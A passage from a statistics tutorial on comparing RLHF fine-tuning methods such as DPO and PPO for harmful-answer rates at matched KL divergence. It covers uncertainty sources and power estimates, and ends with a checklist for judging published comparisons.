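| DPO | 9% (7 nats) | 7.0% | 5.0% and 9.0% |
| Rejection sampling | 11% (9 nats) | 7.5% | 5.6% and 9.7% |
| PPO | 29% (15 nats) | 10.0% | 6.5% and 14.5% |

At the last points, PPO's rate of harmful answers is three times DPO's, but PPO has also moved more than twice as far in KL. At 5 nats, the gap shrinks to 3 percentage points. If the researcher treats all 2,500 answers per method as independent, this difference has a standard error of 0.8 points and a p-value of about 0.0001. PPO also looks worse than rejection sampling, with a p-value of 0.002, and worse than best-of-n. All three differences remain significant after Holm's correction, so one would naively conclude that PPO is the least safe method at equal KL.

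This analysis ignores most of the uncertainty. At 5 nats, the five PPO runs answered 6.5%, 8.0%, 9.5%, 11.5% and 14.5% of the requests, and the DPO runs answered 5.0%, 6.2%, 7.0%, 7.8% and 9.0%. Each method's KL estimates have a shared standard error of 0.5 nats, and we treat the errors as independent between methods. Near 5 nats, PPO's failure rate rises by 2 percentage points per nat and DPO's by 1.

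| Source of uncertainty | Standard error of the PPO–DPO difference |
|---|---|
| Variation between runs | 1.6 points |
| Choice of safety prompts, with pairing | 0.9 points |
| Shared error in KL | 1.1 points |
| Total | 2.1 points |

The total standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. The 95% interval for the difference now runs from −1.4 to 7.4 points, with a p-value of 0.17. The 90% interval runs from −0.6 to 6.6 points, so we can't conclude that the methods are equivalent within 3 points either.

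PPO against best-of-n still has a p-value of 0.035, but Holm's correction requires the smallest of the six p-values to be at most 0.0083. If the reference model often gives the same stock refusal, the formula also overstates best-of-n's KL, and the true gap is smaller. The other four pairs all have p-values above 0.1.

At 5 nats, PPO may be as much as 7 points less safe than DPO, or about equally safe. More runs alone wouldn't settle which, because the errors from sampling prompts and estimating KL would remain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, the researcher would need about 20 runs per method and four times as many prompts for both the safety test and the KL estimates.

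### Questions for judging a published comparison

| Question | Sign that something is wrong |
|---|---|
| Did every method reach the KL values at which the paper compares them? | A fitted curve continues past a method's last point. |
| How did the researchers measure KL? | The paper gives only $\beta$ or a value from the training log, with no error bars. |
| Did every method get an equally thorough search for good settings? | One method has a large grid and another has library defaults. |
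| Did the methods share prompts, labels and a reference model? | DPO used a public dataset, while PPO used fresh answers and a stronger reward model. |
| Is the judge of quality independent of the training reward? | The judge and the proxy reward model come from the same model family. |
| Could the safety measure have shown a difference? | Nearly every score is within a point of 0% or 100%. |
| How many times did the researchers train each method? | There is one run per method, or different seeds give identical scores. |
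| Do the intervals include variation between runs and error in KL? | The sample size is the total number of answers or checkpoints. |
| How many comparisons did the researchers make? | The paper reports one striking result from many measures, without a correction. |
| What supports a claim of "no difference"? | The only evidence is a p-value above 0.05, or the margin appeared after the results. |
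| Can readers repeat the analysis prompt by prompt? | The researchers kept only averages. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), an equivalence claim rests on three run averages because the records didn't link answers to the same question. |
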